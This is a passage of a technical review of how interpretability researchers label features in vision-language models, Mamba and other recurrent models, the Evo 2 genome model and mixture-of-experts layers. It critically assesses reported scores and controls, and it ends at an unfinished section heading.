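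Steering changed the model's answer for only 11 of 100 object features when the input was a plain white image and the question "What do you see in this image?"

The release is unusually complete for a vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues presented the work at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2025 and put the code on GitHub. LMMs-Lab's *Multimodal-SAE* collection on Hugging Face includes the trained dictionary (*llama3-llava-next-8b-hf-sae-131k*), a demo, and a dataset of explanations (*llava-sae-explanations-5k*). Judging by its name and the subset's size, the dataset covers about 4% of the dictionary. The subject model dates from 2024, but the dataset is still a public source of descriptions made from image activations.

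Other releases leave the features unlabeled. *SAE-V* (2025), for example, offers only the weights of three dictionaries trained with images and two ordinary SAEs, for models based on LLaVA-NeXT and Chameleon.

### Five samples and a heat map

The two 2026 papers from Oxford mainly study what changes inside a language model when it learns to handle images, and label features as a side task. Naghashyar and colleagues start from a published dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B and continue training it on LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built on that Llama. They then look for features that changed direction and are active on questions about images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the MMDiff dictionaries, extends this approach to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5.

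The labelling works the same way in both papers:

1. Pick up to five of the samples that activate the feature most. Each is an image with a question or statement about it.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini for one short sentence beginning "this neuron activates for".
3. Give the model the description along with held-out samples that activate the feature and random ones, and ask which of them match. Repeat this for two short rounds.
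4. Record the F1 score of its answers, and review the results lightly by hand.

One feature in layer 16 got the description "facing direction relations", with an F1 of 0.8. Its top samples included objects facing towards or away from each other.

In a second version, the explainer and the judge also get heat maps of where the attention heads that contribute most to the feature attend in the image. To estimate which heads these are, the team compares a normal run with one in which an average vector replaces every image patch, and uses gradients to approximate how much each head's change affects the feature.

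The dictionaries in these papers were trained only on text positions, so a feature's activation can mark a word in the question but not a region of the image. Without the heat map, the explainer's input doesn't show which part of the image mattered.

Both papers report, in one sentence of an appendix, that the heat maps typically raise F1 by about 0.2. Both call this an early result, and neither gives the number of features behind it. Naghashyar and colleagues describe the labelling as a "preliminary inspection", and Batra and colleagues use it as a "qualitative validation layer". F1 can also change a lot in a small test. If five samples should match and the judge accepts four of them plus one wrong one, F1 is 0.8. Accepting the fifth matching sample as well would raise it to 0.91.

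It is also unclear whether the gain comes from better descriptions or from easier checking, since the judge sees the heat maps too. To find out, someone could write descriptions with and without heat maps and have the same judge score both sets without seeing the maps.

### Is it the picture or the question?

The F1 check can be misleading for the last row of the dog table. If a feature is active on the word "facing" in the question, the samples that activate it will mostly contain that word, and random samples mostly won't. A judge could then get a high F1 from the questions alone, even if the feature didn't depend on the image at all.

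Batra and colleagues have two better tests for this. One replaces the question with neutral prompts, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", and drops features that stop being active. About 60% of the candidate spatial features passed in their main account. For InternVL3.5, they estimate from a sample of 400 that about 2,800 of 28,955 passed. The test is easy to pass, because a feature only has to stay slightly active on any one of the prompts.

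The other test keeps the text and changes the image. The table shows how much the average activation changed in PaliGemma 2, for features that the team had selected for three kinds of task:

| Features | Another image from the dataset | Plain grey image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe requests | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Text in images | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

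Batra and colleagues conclude that the features are grounded in the image. The image clearly has some effect, but the spatial features keep about 87% of their activation when the image is pure noise, so most of their activity must come from the text or from something that any image would produce. "Spatial relations mentioned in a question, especially when the image fits" might be a more accurate description than "spatial relations".

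Removing a feature gives independent evidence about what it does. When Naghashyar and colleagues removed one feature's direction at the text positions in LLaVA-MORE, accuracy on questions about "above" fell by 15.5 percentage points, while accuracy on general image questions fell by 0.1 points. This result supports a label like "above" much more strongly than an F1 of 0.8 does, but it doesn't show whether the feature responds to the word, the layout of the picture, or a match between them.

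### When the dictionary learned only from text

Gemma Scope 2 is the largest set of dictionaries for models that accept images, but McDougall and colleagues trained it only on text. Its labels can be accurate for text without describing what the features represent on image patches. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 also accept images, so anyone applying a dictionary for one of these models to images should first check whether its training data and exemplars included image positions.

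There are reasons to expect a poor fit on patches. Naghashyar and colleagues measured the fraction of variance that their dictionaries failed to explain, averaged over layers:

| Positions used in training | Starting point | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text dictionary | 0.005 |
| Image only | Text dictionary | 0.037 |
| Both | Text dictionary | 0.032 |
| Both | Random | 0.050 |

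Even after further training on images, the image-only dictionary had about seven times as much error as the text-only one. The mismatch is worst in the early layers, where the projector's output is least like the vectors for words. A dictionary with no training on images would presumably have even more error.

New labels can't fully fix this, because an SAE has features only for patterns that help it reconstruct its training data. Zhang and colleagues found many features for colours, shapes and textures that are active across most images. An SAE trained on text may have no feature for a particular texture, and would then spread that texture's activity over features with unrelated labels.

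Labels for the original text features are likely to work better at text positions, where they are probably still roughly right even in a conversation about a picture. Batra and colleagues compared PaliGemma 2's adapted dictionary with the original text dictionary and found that 96.4% of the features had kept their direction. However, the adapted dictionary started from the original and trained on only 50,000 samples, which makes large changes less likely.

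A small test would settle much of this for Gemma 3. Someone could run captioned photographs through the model, find the image patches where each labelled feature is most active, and ask a vision-language model whether the existing label fits them. Features whose labels don't fit could get a separate image description, as in Rajaram and colleagues' procedure.

### Trained explainers

Transluce's explainer and the natural language autoencoders for Gemma 3 were trained only on text, so neither was trained to explain activations produced by images.

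One of these autoencoders can still process the vector from an image patch, because it has the right size, but the explanation would be hard to trust. The verbalizer was not trained on such vectors, and it already invents details about ordinary text. The reconstructor offers a partial check, since a large error would show that the explanation had lost most of the vector's information. A small error would be more encouraging, but someone would still have to compare the explanation with the picture.

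Training on patches would need a replacement for the excerpt summaries that start the text version of the process, such as captions of the region around each patch. Steering may work without such training data. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes, as its title indicates, using steering to explain visual features.

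## Mamba and other recurrent models

Recurrent models have different layers from transformers, whereas adding images to a transformer changes only its inputs. An attention head can take information from any earlier token, so a transformer must store something for each one, and its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent model keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. Mamba, released in 2023, is probably the best-known recent example.

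### The state-space recurrence

Mamba is a state-space model. Each layer splits its input into channels, and each channel follows two equations:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input at token $t$, a single number, and $h_t$ is its state, a short list of numbers. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ sets how the new input enters, and $C_t$ turns the state into the channel's output $y_t$.

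In earlier state-space models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same at every token. Mamba is "selective", meaning that they depend on the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input. The step size controls how much the model keeps of the old state relative to how much it admits of the new input.

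Suppose a channel's state is one number, and its inputs over three tokens are 8, 1 and 3. With $A$ fixed at 0.5 and $B$ at 1, the state goes from 8 to 5 to 5.5, a blend of all three inputs. A selective channel could store the 8, then set $A_t$ close to 1 and $B_t$ close to 0 for the next two tokens. The state would stay near 8, so the model could still use the first token much later.

The recurrence is one part of a Mamba block. The block expands the residual stream into a larger number of channels and mixes each channel's values over the last four tokens, a step called a convolution. It then runs the recurrence, multiplies the result $s$ by a gate $g$, and adds it back to the stream $r$:

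$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + W_o\,(s^{(l)} \circ g^{(l)})$$

The symbol $\circ$ means channel-by-channel multiplication. This single block replaces both the attention heads and the MLP layer of a transformer, so Mamba has no MLP neurons to describe.

### Three things to describe

A copy of Mamba-130m's configuration on Hugging Face lists a residual stream of 768 numbers, 1,536 channels per block, 16 state numbers per channel, and 24 layers. Each layer's state therefore has $1{,}536 \times 16 = 24{,}576$ numbers, 32 times the width of the residual stream. A transformer with a 768-number stream and standard attention would store that many numbers per layer after 16 tokens, but the amount would keep growing with each new token.

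These parts suggest three candidate units:

| Candidate unit | How many in Mamba-130m | What its activation at a token reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream feature | As many as the dictionary has | What the stream contains at that token |
| Channel inside the block | 1,536 per layer | What the block computes at that token |
| Piece of the recurrent state | 24,576 numbers per layer, or directions among them | Anything since the start of the text |

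The describe-and-score loop should work on residual-stream features with almost no changes, because each feature has one activation per token. The loop also suits channels, which are the closest thing Mamba has to neurons. Like neurons, many channels are probably polysemantic.

The recurrent state is harder to explain automatically. If part of it stores a name for 200 tokens, its activation could be high throughout, and an explainer that sees only short excerpts might never see the name. Roy and colleagues make the related point that features from the state may represent patterns over time instead of properties of single tokens.

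Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found another complication. They gave Mamba-130m random sequences in which token A came just before token B and later appeared again. To predict B after the second A, the model must have stored the pair. The team replaced the recurrence's input, one position at a time, with its value from a sequence that had a different B. In layer 17, which mattered most, replacing the input at the token after B lowered the model's score for B by 9 to 17 points, depending on the distance between the two As, while replacing it at B itself had almost no effect.

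Mamba wrote B into its state one token late. This is possible because the convolution combines neighbouring tokens before the layer writes to its state, but Wang and colleagues don't know why the model does it. Anyone describing what a layer writes would therefore often mark the wrong word by putting brackets around the active token.

### Does Mamba learn the same features as a transformer?

If Mamba learns features similar to a transformer's, descriptions of the transformer's features might carry over to Mamba. Wang and colleagues compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size with the same tokenizer and training data. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then ran a million tokens of web text through both models and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activations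 had the highest Pearson correlation with it.

A correlation is hard to judge on its own, because two SAEs trained on the same model don't learn exactly the same features either. The team therefore made two further comparisons:

| What Pythia's features were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
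| Features from a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered feature similarity by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a similarity above 0.95. Pythia's neurons and Mamba's channels showed almost no similarity, which is a good reason to prefer features as units. Results for RWKV, another recurrent design, were similar but slightly lower.

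The comparison somewhat favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers as the second Pythia model, and therefore twice as many candidate features, which makes a high best match more likely.

The strongest matches, with correlations near 1, were the least interesting because they mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two models' features shared a theme but were most active on different examples. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were usually uninterpretable. Someone could copy a label from a Pythia feature to its match in Mamba and score it on Mamba's activations. I expect this to work well for labels like "semicolons" and less well for the abstract features that people most want described.

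### A second comparison, with unequal dictionaries

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues reported even closer agreement between Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (September 2026). They downloaded a public dictionary for Pythia but trained their own for Mamba because they found no robust public SAE for its middle layers. Both dictionaries read the residual stream about halfway through the model.

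The team recorded where each feature was active over ten million tokens of Wikipedia, ignoring how strongly, and measured the overlap:

$$J = \frac{\text{tokens where both features are active}}{\text{tokens where at least one is active}}$$

A Mamba feature counts as aligned if its best match in Pythia has an overlap above 0.35, and 99.98% of the features passed. But the highest overlap for any feature was 0.41, so even the best pair was active together on fewer than half of the tokens where either was active.

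Nagaraj and colleagues based the threshold on the observed range of scores and left a comparison with random pairs to future work. That comparison matters a lot because two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would have an overlap of about 0.33 by chance. Features in a good dictionary are active far less often, but without knowing how often these ones are, it's hard to tell whether 0.35 is impressive. I don't think the 99.98% figure adds much to Wang and colleagues' result.

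The team also acknowledges that the difference in dictionary size is a confound. The Pythia dictionary has 32,768 features and the Mamba one has 12,288. The larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more chances to match, which could inflate the overlap. The smaller Mamba dictionary may also force unrelated things into one feature.

This second effect weakens the paper's other main suggestion, that Mamba's fixed state makes it combine unrelated bits of formatting. The evidence is one pair of features. The Pythia feature responded to line breaks after times in tables, while its match in Mamba also responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters inside a Spanish film title. A Mamba dictionary of the same size as Pythia's might have split these into separate features. Nagaraj and colleagues argue that the architecture is the more likely cause, but they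 present this as a hypothesis.

Neither team repeated its comparison on an untrained Mamba, a control that proved important in a study by Roy and colleagues. Roy and colleagues trained SAEs on the hidden states of a small Mamba that processes stock market data, then tested whether the features identified rising, falling and flat markets. An early version of the study got a perfect F1 score, but only because the model had been trained on the labels and some of its inputs had helped define them. With both removed, F1 fell to 0.398. An SAE on an untrained Mamba scored 0.364, and a simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435.

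The same control would help with language. An untrained model still gives each token its own vector, so its features might match many of Pythia's single-token features, which have the highest correlations.

### WriteSAE: a dictionary for the state

All of the language dictionaries so far read the residual stream. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studies what some newer recurrent layers write to their state. In Gated DeltaNet, the design that Qwen3.5 uses for its recurrent layers, the state of each head is a matrix $S_t$:

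$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ scales down the old state, and the term with $k_t k_t^\top$ clears what the state had stored under the key $k_t$. The last term writes the new value $v_t$ under that key, with strength $\beta_t$. At later tokens, the model reads the state by multiplying it by a query vector.

The write $k_t v_t^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. For example, if $k = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 0, 1)$, then

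$$k v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 6 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An SAE on the residual stream learns vectors, which can't replace a head's write to its recurrent state because that write is a matrix. One could flatten the state into a vector and train an ordinary SAE on it. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix, so each learned direction would have 16,384 numbers. But such a direction, reshaped into a matrix, may be a mixture of several writes.

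WriteSAE also takes in the flattened state, but it has to rebuild it from "atoms" that are themselves outer products. An atom needs only 256 numbers, and it has the same shape as one of the model's own writes. This allows a direct test:

1. Find a token at which an atom is active.
2. Remove the model's write at that token and put the atom in its place, scaled by its activation.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones.
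4. Repeat with the write deleted and nothing in its place, and with a random atom.

For one head in each of layers 1, 9 and 17 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the atom did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 for the atom, 1.09 for deletion and 2.02 for a random atom, where 0 would mean no change.

Beating deletion is a fairly easy test, though. In layer 1, the median divergence was 2.07 with the atom and 2.82 with deletion, so the atom recovered only part of the write's effect. Young also reports that deleting one class of atoms wherever they were active raised the model's loss by only 0.005 bits per token, which is hard to reconcile with such large effects from deleting a single write.

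Young also flattened the state, trained an ordinary SAE on it, and converted its most active direction into the nearest outer product. The table shows how often each method beat deletion:

| Model and layer | WriteSAE | Flattened SAE, converted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B, layer 12 | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12 | 48% | – |

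The special design made no difference on the paper's main model. It helped on Mamba-2, where the atoms were adapted to match the different shape of the model's writes. In a larger test on the same Mamba-2 layer, WriteSAE reached 88.1%. On RWKV-7 and the larger Qwen model, the atoms did no better than deletion. Young attributes the failure on the larger Qwen to the training objective, which rewards rebuilding the state accurately but doesn't require atoms to line up with individual writes.

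The atoms can also be used for steering, at least in the small Qwen model. A formula based on the model's gates, queries and output weights predicts which direction to write in order to promote a chosen word. Young tried it on words the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. Writing the direction at three consecutive positions made the word appear in every continuation, up from a third. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

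A dataset of descriptions for these atoms would apply to only one set of weights, and anyone who retrained the dictionary would have to write new descriptions. When Young retrained it from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared in nearly the same form.

### Which of these features have descriptions?

Three papers on Mamba and other recurrent models name or describe some features, but none presents a scored dataset of descriptions. Wang and colleagues show model-written labels for four example pairs. They also showed GPT-4o features' top exemplars, but asked it only to rate how complex and how consistent each feature was. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a handful of features by hand, such as one for the "External links" heading at the end of Wikipedia articles. Young gives a few atoms names like "delimiter gate" and "proper-noun register", and has released code and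 trained weights.

Someone with Wang and colleagues' dictionaries could still produce one for Mamba's residual stream with a pipeline such as Delphi.

### Hybrid models

Many newer models combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. Qwen3.5 is one of them, and Neuronpedia already has labelled dictionaries for it, so descriptions exist for a model that is partly recurrent. Young identifies layers 1, 9 and 17 of Qwen3.5-0.8B and layer 12 of the 4B version as recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. The types of other layers are listed in each model's configuration file.

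The labelled dictionary for Qwen3.5-0.8B reads the residual stream at layer 11. By then, layers 1 and 9 have added their results to the stream, so some of the dictionary's features may depend on information a recurrent layer retrieved. As with any residual-stream dictionary, the labels don't show which features these are.

The dictionary also can't show what a layer has stored but not yet read. Suppose layer 9 writes a character's name to its state early in a story, and the model doesn't use the name until the last page. In between, the name may be absent from the residual stream, so no feature there would be active for it. A dictionary of the state might pick it up. In a transformer, that information stays in the stored keys and values of the token where the name appeared, and a dictionary applied to the stream at that token can usually find the name. This works for the recurrent model too,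 but it shows only that the name was once there, not whether the state has kept it.

### Evo 2, a model that reads DNA

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. It combines attention layers with StripedHyena layers, which are based on convolutions, so it is neither a plain transformer nor purely recurrent. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) excluded an earlier StripedHyena language model for this reason.

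Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. According to *Interpreting Evo 2*, it concentrated on layer 26 of 32, a StripedHyena layer, because that layer's features initially looked the most biologically interesting. Goodfire trained the released dictionary, *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, on DNA from both bacteria and more complex organisms. Its model card doesn't mention any feature descriptions. In September 2026, Goodfire's Hugging Face page listed no other dictionary for Evo 2, and neither of its two public datasets appeared to contain descriptions.

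The usual loop has an obvious problem here. Mukherjee, in *contrastive feature search*, points out that a language model can't look at a feature's top stretches of A, C, G and T and work out what they share. Expert biologists can't either, unless they have annotations. The Evo 2 team therefore started from known concepts and searched for features that matched them. To find features for coding regions, the parts of DNA that specify proteins, they averaged the feature activations $f_t$ inside and outside those regions and took the difference:

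$$d = \operatorname{mean}_{t \in \text{coding}}(f_t) - \operatorname{mean}_{t \notin \text{coding}}(f_t)$$

The features with the largest values in $d$ are the candidates, and an F1 score against the annotations tests them. The subtraction matters because a feature can be highly active in coding regions without being specific to them. Suppose one feature responds to bacterial DNA in general and averages 5.0 inside coding regions and 4.9 outside, while another averages 2.0 inside and 0.1 outside. The second is the better candidate because its difference is larger (1.9 against 0.1), even though the first is more active in coding regions.

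This method found features for coding regions, certain protein shapes, some kinds of RNA, and prophages (viral DNA inserted into a bacterial genome). Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays selected features across 100 bacterial genomes, ranked by how accurately they detect a known concept. But the method finds features only for concepts that biologists have already annotated. Most of the dictionary's 32,768 features remain unnamed, and any that represent something new to biology would be among them.

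Even the named features may be less reliable than they look. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the prophage feature on its own genomes. In some genomes the feature was active in the right places, but in others it was noisy or active mostly elsewhere. Its average Matthews correlation (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. That is respectable for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages, but "prophage" describes it only roughly.

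Layer 26 may not be the best layer to study, either. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found SAE features more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 tests, and features from intermediate layers did particularly well.

Goodfire's *evee explaining genetic variants* also gives written explanations, based on Evo 2, of 4.2 million variants in human DNA. Each one is a hypothesis about what a particular mutation does in the body. People could easily mistake these explanations for feature descriptions, but they don't describe parts of the model.

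## Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer changes the computation done at each token, whereas recurrent layers change how a model carries information from one token to the next. An MoE layer replaces one large MLP with many small ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. The model can then have many more parameters than it uses on any one token, and this design has become the usual way to build very large language models.

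### How the router picks experts

The usual router has one vector $r_i$ for each expert. It multiplies each of these by the token's vector $x$ to get a score, keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_i = r_i \cdot x, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} e^{s_j}}$$

All other experts get a weight of 0. The layer's output is the weighted sum

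$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two don't run. Details vary between models, and some have shared experts that run on every token regardless of the router.

Inside, an expert is an ordinary small MLP, and the entries of $h$ are its neurons:

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad E_i(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

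Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

### Four things to describe

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 of them per token. Each expert has 768 neurons. Alibaba's Qwen team also trained SAEs on the model's residual stream for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), so the model has four kinds of unit that could get a description:

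| What gets the description | Its activation at a token | How many |
|---|---|---|
| A whole expert | No obvious number, since its output is a vector | 48 × 128 = 6,144 |
| A neuron inside an expert | One entry of $h$, if the expert runs | 6,144 × 768 = 4,718,592 |
| The router's direction for an expert | The score $s_i$ | 6,144 |
| A residual-stream feature after the layer | The feature's activation | 32,768 or 131,072 per layer |

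Llama-3.1-8B, whose neurons Transluce described, has 458,752 neurons, about a tenth as many as Qwen. A researcher describing all of Qwen's neurons would also need about 16 times as much text to observe each one as often as in Llama, because an average Qwen expert runs on one token in 16.

A neuron's description also depends on the router. Suppose a neuron responds to any closing bracket, but the router sends its expert only tokens from LaTeX, a typesetting language. Every exemplar will then be a closing bracket in LaTeX. The description "closing brackets in LaTeX" would correctly predict when the neuron is active, even though the neuron would also respond to closing brackets in other text if the router sent them to its expert.

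The router's direction for an expert fits the describe-and-score loop most easily, because it gives a number at every token, including those where the expert doesn't run. But its description would cover only when the expert is likely to run, not what it computes. A residual-stream feature reflects the result of that computation, but its activation doesn't show which experts contributed to it.

### Are expert neurons easier to describe?

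An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons may have less need to represent several unrelated concepts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested this on six MoE models and six dense models, which have ordinary MLP layers.

They used 58 simple concepts, such as adjectives, LaTeX superscripts, function calls in code and capitalised words. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept, and trained small classifiers called probes to recognise it from $k$ neurons. They chose the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples. If a probe does as well with one neuron as with 64, a single neuron probably represents the concept.

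In the MoE models, a single neuron often came close to the best F1 score. The dense models did much worse with one neuron but came closer as the number of neurons, $k$, grew. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about a billion parameters per token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

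The comparison favors the MoE models in some ways, though. For each concept, the team trained a probe on every layer of a dense model and on every expert of an MoE model, then reported the best result, which came from 32 probes for OLMo-7B and 1,024 for OLMoE. Each expert's probe also used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. In OLMoE, this leaves an average of about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, and about 156 after setting aside three quarters for training. The best of 1,024 results on small samples will tend to look better than it is. The number of probes might also explain part of the trend with sparser routing, because Mixtral has 256 experts in total and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144.

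Routing can also unbalance the sample. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. A fairer comparison would rebalance the tokens after routing, choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another. The finding is plausible and agrees with earlier work on toy models, but these results probably overstate the difference.

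### Labelling a whole expert

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are coherent enough to describe as single units. Describing them this way would reduce the number of descriptions for Qwen3-30B-A3B by a factor of 768.

The router's weight would be a poor measure of an expert's activation, because an expert can get a high weight and still output almost nothing. The team instead used the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream:

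$$a_i(x) = g_i \,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

They then adapted the usual loop:

1. Take one 32-token excerpt from each of about 62,500 documents.
2. Rank the excerpts by the expert's highest activation on any token, and keep the top 40.
3. Show 20 of them to the explainer, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with the three next tokens that the expert promotes most at its peaks. The explainer writes one sentence.
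4. Give the same model the sentence and 20 new excerpts, of which 10 strongly activate this expert and 10 strongly activate others in the same layer. Compute the F1 score of its judgements.

The team labelled every expert in eight of OLMoE's 16 layers and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, roughly 1,100 experts in total. Most labels scored above 0.8, and Qwen's often scored above 0.9. These results are good but closer to a trivial baseline than they look, because accepting every excerpt would score 0.67.

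Herbst and colleagues also report that models with sparser routing scored higher, and they contrast Qwen with "denser" models such as ERNIE. But according to their configuration table, ERNIE runs about 9% of its experts per token, which makes it sparser than OLMoE, which runs 12.5%. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

The labels that failed were mostly too narrow. One OLMoE expert was labelled as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming". That label reflected words like "defeat" and "prevail" in the explainer's input but left out ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", which the expert also predicts. It fitted only one of the ten test excerpts it should have matched, for an F1 of 0.18. Another label covered abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 exemplars contained "i.e.", but left out the role of the expert it described in completing "jungle" and "Nissen".

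A high score doesn't rule out a similar mistake on a larger scale. An average OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of the two million tokens in the sample. Its exemplars and the matching test excerpts all come from the 40 tokens where it is most active, so the score gives little evidence of what the expert does on the others.

### Prompts written to trigger an expert

To check whether the labels also predict an expert's effect, Herbst and colleagues had Gemini write new sentences from the labels alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". Gemini wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, and the team checked them by hand.

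They then estimated how much each expert in the layer raised the score of the target word. This estimate, called direct logit attribution, multiplies the expert's output $v$ by the target's column in the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens:

$$A_{v \to t} = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{linear}}(v)^\top\, W_U[:, t]$$

$\mathrm{LN}_{\text{linear}}$ is a linear approximation of the model's final normalisation. In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, 80% of the time it didn't run.

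The top-eight result is weaker than it sounds, because OLMoE runs only eight of the 64 experts in each layer. The rest contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and doesn't lower the target's score is in the top eight. The 80% figure is also close to chance, since a random expert would be idle 87.5% of the time. Together, the results are decent evidence that the labels predict when an expert runs. Only the cases where the labelled expert came first show that it contributed more to the target than the other experts in its layer, and even then its contribution was measured without removing it to see what changes.

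### Steering, blocking and rewriting experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, did change the experts and measure the effect. They trained their own language model of about 80 million parameters, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Its experts are far simpler than Qwen's, because each one reads the stream along one direction and writes along another:

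$$E_i(x) = w^{\text{out}}_i \,\mathrm{Swish}(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x)$$

Each expert in this model is in effect a single neuron with a learned position, called a centroid, in a 64-dimensional space. The router gives each token a position in the same space and picks the experts whose centroids lie at the smallest angles to it.

Each expert writes along only one direction, so that direction is enough to identify the words it promotes. For example, one expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. Ternovtsii and Bilak examined all 8,192 experts by hand and found that about 15% promoted words from a single clear category, while 65% were moderately polysemantic. This seems inconsistent with their description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction", since a single output direction can still promote several unrelated kinds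 of word.

The experiments measured changes in the probability of words from a category:

| Intervention | Words measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Move tokens towards the time expert's centroid | Time | +321% (median of 44 prompts) |
| Move tokens towards the place expert's centroid | Places | +56% (median of 39 prompts) |
| Block the time expert | Time | −33.7% |
| Block the place expert | Places | −23.2% |
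| Block the number expert | Numbers | No change |
| Rewrite the place expert's output direction | Places | −45.8% |

Rewriting is the cleanest test, because it changes only one expert's output and leaves the routing at that layer alone. It had no effect on unrelated prompts. Moving a token towards a centroid is less specific, since it changes the token's angle to every expert in the layer. When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered towards the time expert and a place expert in the same layer at once, the effect on time words fell from +567% to +41%. When they paired the time expert with a number expert in a different layer, the effect fell only to +513%.

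Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control. The model uses about a dozen of its 1,024 experts per layer at each token, so a random one is rarely in use. Blocking the number expert seems to have made no difference for the same reason. A better control would block an expert that was in use but had an unrelated label.

Similar steering worked with an ordinary router, so the special design isn't needed for control. The design does let a researcher find an expert for a topic from the centroids, whereas with the ordinary router the team had to run text through the model first. These results don't show that one sentence can capture an expert with 768 neurons, which can write in a different direction at every token.

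### Specialists in what?

Researchers have long disagreed about what experts specialise in. Some have found experts for broad subjects such as biology or code, while others have found that routing mostly follows individual tokens and grammar. Herbst and colleagues think that both accounts are incomplete and that most experts perform narrow tasks. Their examples include an expert for chemical suffixes such as "-amine", one that continues phrases after "and" or "or", and one that closes LaTeX brackets. A few are closer to subject experts, such as one in Qwen3-30B-A3B that responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

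They support this with a measure that doesn't use the labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens and measured how much the mix of clusters each expert promotes differs from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

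Some of that gap comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose an expert promotes only words about bees, in a layer that promotes bees and wasps equally. The expert differs from the average if bees and wasps have separate clusters, but not if one cluster covers all insects. Merging clusters can never increase this difference, so finer clusters would tend to give higher scores for almost any set of experts. The comparison with randomly drawn tokens, which the team used to rule out sampling noise, doesn't correct for this.

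### The standing committee

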